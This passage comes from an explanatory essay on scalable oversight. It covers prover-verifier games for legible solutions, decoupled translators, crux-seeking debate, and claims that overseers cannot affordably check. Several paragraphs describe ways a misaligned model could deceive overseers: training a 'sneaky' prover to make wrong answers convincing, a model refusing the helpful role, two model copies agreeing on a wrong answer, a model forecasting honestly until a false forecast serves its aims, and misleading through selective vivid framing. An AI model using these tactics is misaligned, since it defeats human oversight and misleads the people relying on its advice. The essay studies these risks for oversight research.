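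A model could also learn to write explanations that people find easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family and school maths problems with known answers. They rewarded a large model in its helpful role for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier, typically trained with about a thousandth of the large model's compute, then learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones using examples from both roles, and the cycle repeated.

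People then had 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to judge and eventually almost unreadable. The helpful model's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds, ending up about as easy as before training. The helpful model also solved considerably more problems than it had at the start, but fewer than the model trained only for correctness (about 60% compared with 80%). Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*.

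This differs from the RLHF experiments, in which training made wrong answers more convincing, because here the reward depended on the true answer as well as on the verifier. Needing the true answer limits the method to problems with known answers, unless training on them also leads the model to write checkable solutions to other problems, which Kirchner and colleagues did not test. The verifier also had to be the right size. One ten times smaller made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

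The same training produced a model that was better at deceiving people. Human judges became less accurate on the sneaky solutions over the rounds, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this result came from a pilot study with design flaws. An overseer can ask a trained model to play the helpful role but can't be sure that a misaligned model will comply. The overseer can still use the verifier, which was trained on deceptive solutions, but some of the attacks that Kirchner and colleagues tried against it still worked.

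In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) removed the loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems. The other, a "translator", rewrites the solution in a form that a small verifier can check, without changing the answer. Training penalises the translator for making a wrong answer convincing.

| Model | Accuracy on school maths |
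|---|---|
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

Kim and Lee suggest that the third model may have done badly partly because it had to write its solution without reasoning first. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. As with the factors of 91, an unfaithful translation could still be useful to an overseer who checks it.

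### Searching for the point of disagreement

Two models that give different answers can also help an overseer decide what to check. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrow from human mediation in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. The models look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends, instead of defending fixed positions. Each may then keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker judge receives either an agreed answer or a narrower dispute.

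On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate. The tests covered questions where the two models began with different answers and at least one was right. Debaters had to keep defending their first answer, so the judge always had to settle the dispute, whereas the collaborating models could often settle it themselves.

This makes the result less relevant to persuasion than the 13-point gain suggests. In their theory, Jiang and colleagues assume that the judge nearly always accepts any answer the models agree on, and they show that accuracy then depends mostly on the models and very little on the judge. They call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap". They also assume that the models are broadly honest, and say that a dishonest model would threaten their method as much as debate. Two copies of a misaligned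 model could agree on the same wrong answer.

Searching for the crux of a disagreement fits the stricter rule better than relying on the models' agreement. If two models disagree about the login change because they disagree about whether a function resets the clock, the reviewer can run that function. If the models then agreed, their agreement would add nothing to the result.

### Claims with no affordable check

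Zhang and colleagues limit their protocol to claims that are definitely true or false and that the overseer can test within budget. They exclude contested judgements, questions about people's preferences, and claims about how a program behaves on every possible input. A passed check can still mislead if the formal claim differs slightly from the one the overseer cares about, or if the records the check relies on are wrong.

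Forecasts are hard to check because the decisive evidence arrives after the overseer has to decide. If a model recommends building a power station because demand will double by 2040, the overseer can check today's demand and the arithmetic, but not demand in 2040. Checking the model's record on short-term forecasts helps against a careless model, but much less against one that forecasts honestly until a false forecast would serve its aims.

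Value judgements may have no agreed answer to check against. A hospital can verify how many patients each of two treatments would save, but not whether a year of life for a child should count for more than a year for an adult. A model could mislead the hospital about this without saying anything false, for instance by describing one group of patients more vividly.

Claims about research strategy have both problems. A claim that one line of research is more promising than another may take years to test, and nobody may ever learn what the abandoned line would have produced. The best reasons for such a choice often come from experience that an expert can't break down into checkable steps.

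An overseer who by default rejected every claim they could not fully check would lose much of what a capable model could offer. The overseer can instead check the parts that can be checked and treat the rest as unsupported opinion. But a model could surround a doubtful recommendation with dozens of accurate figures, and an overseer who verified them all might come to trust the recommendation too. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, a check counts only to the extent that a false claim would be likely to fail it. If the figures would be the same whether the recommendation was good or bad, verifying them leaves the evidence for it at 1.
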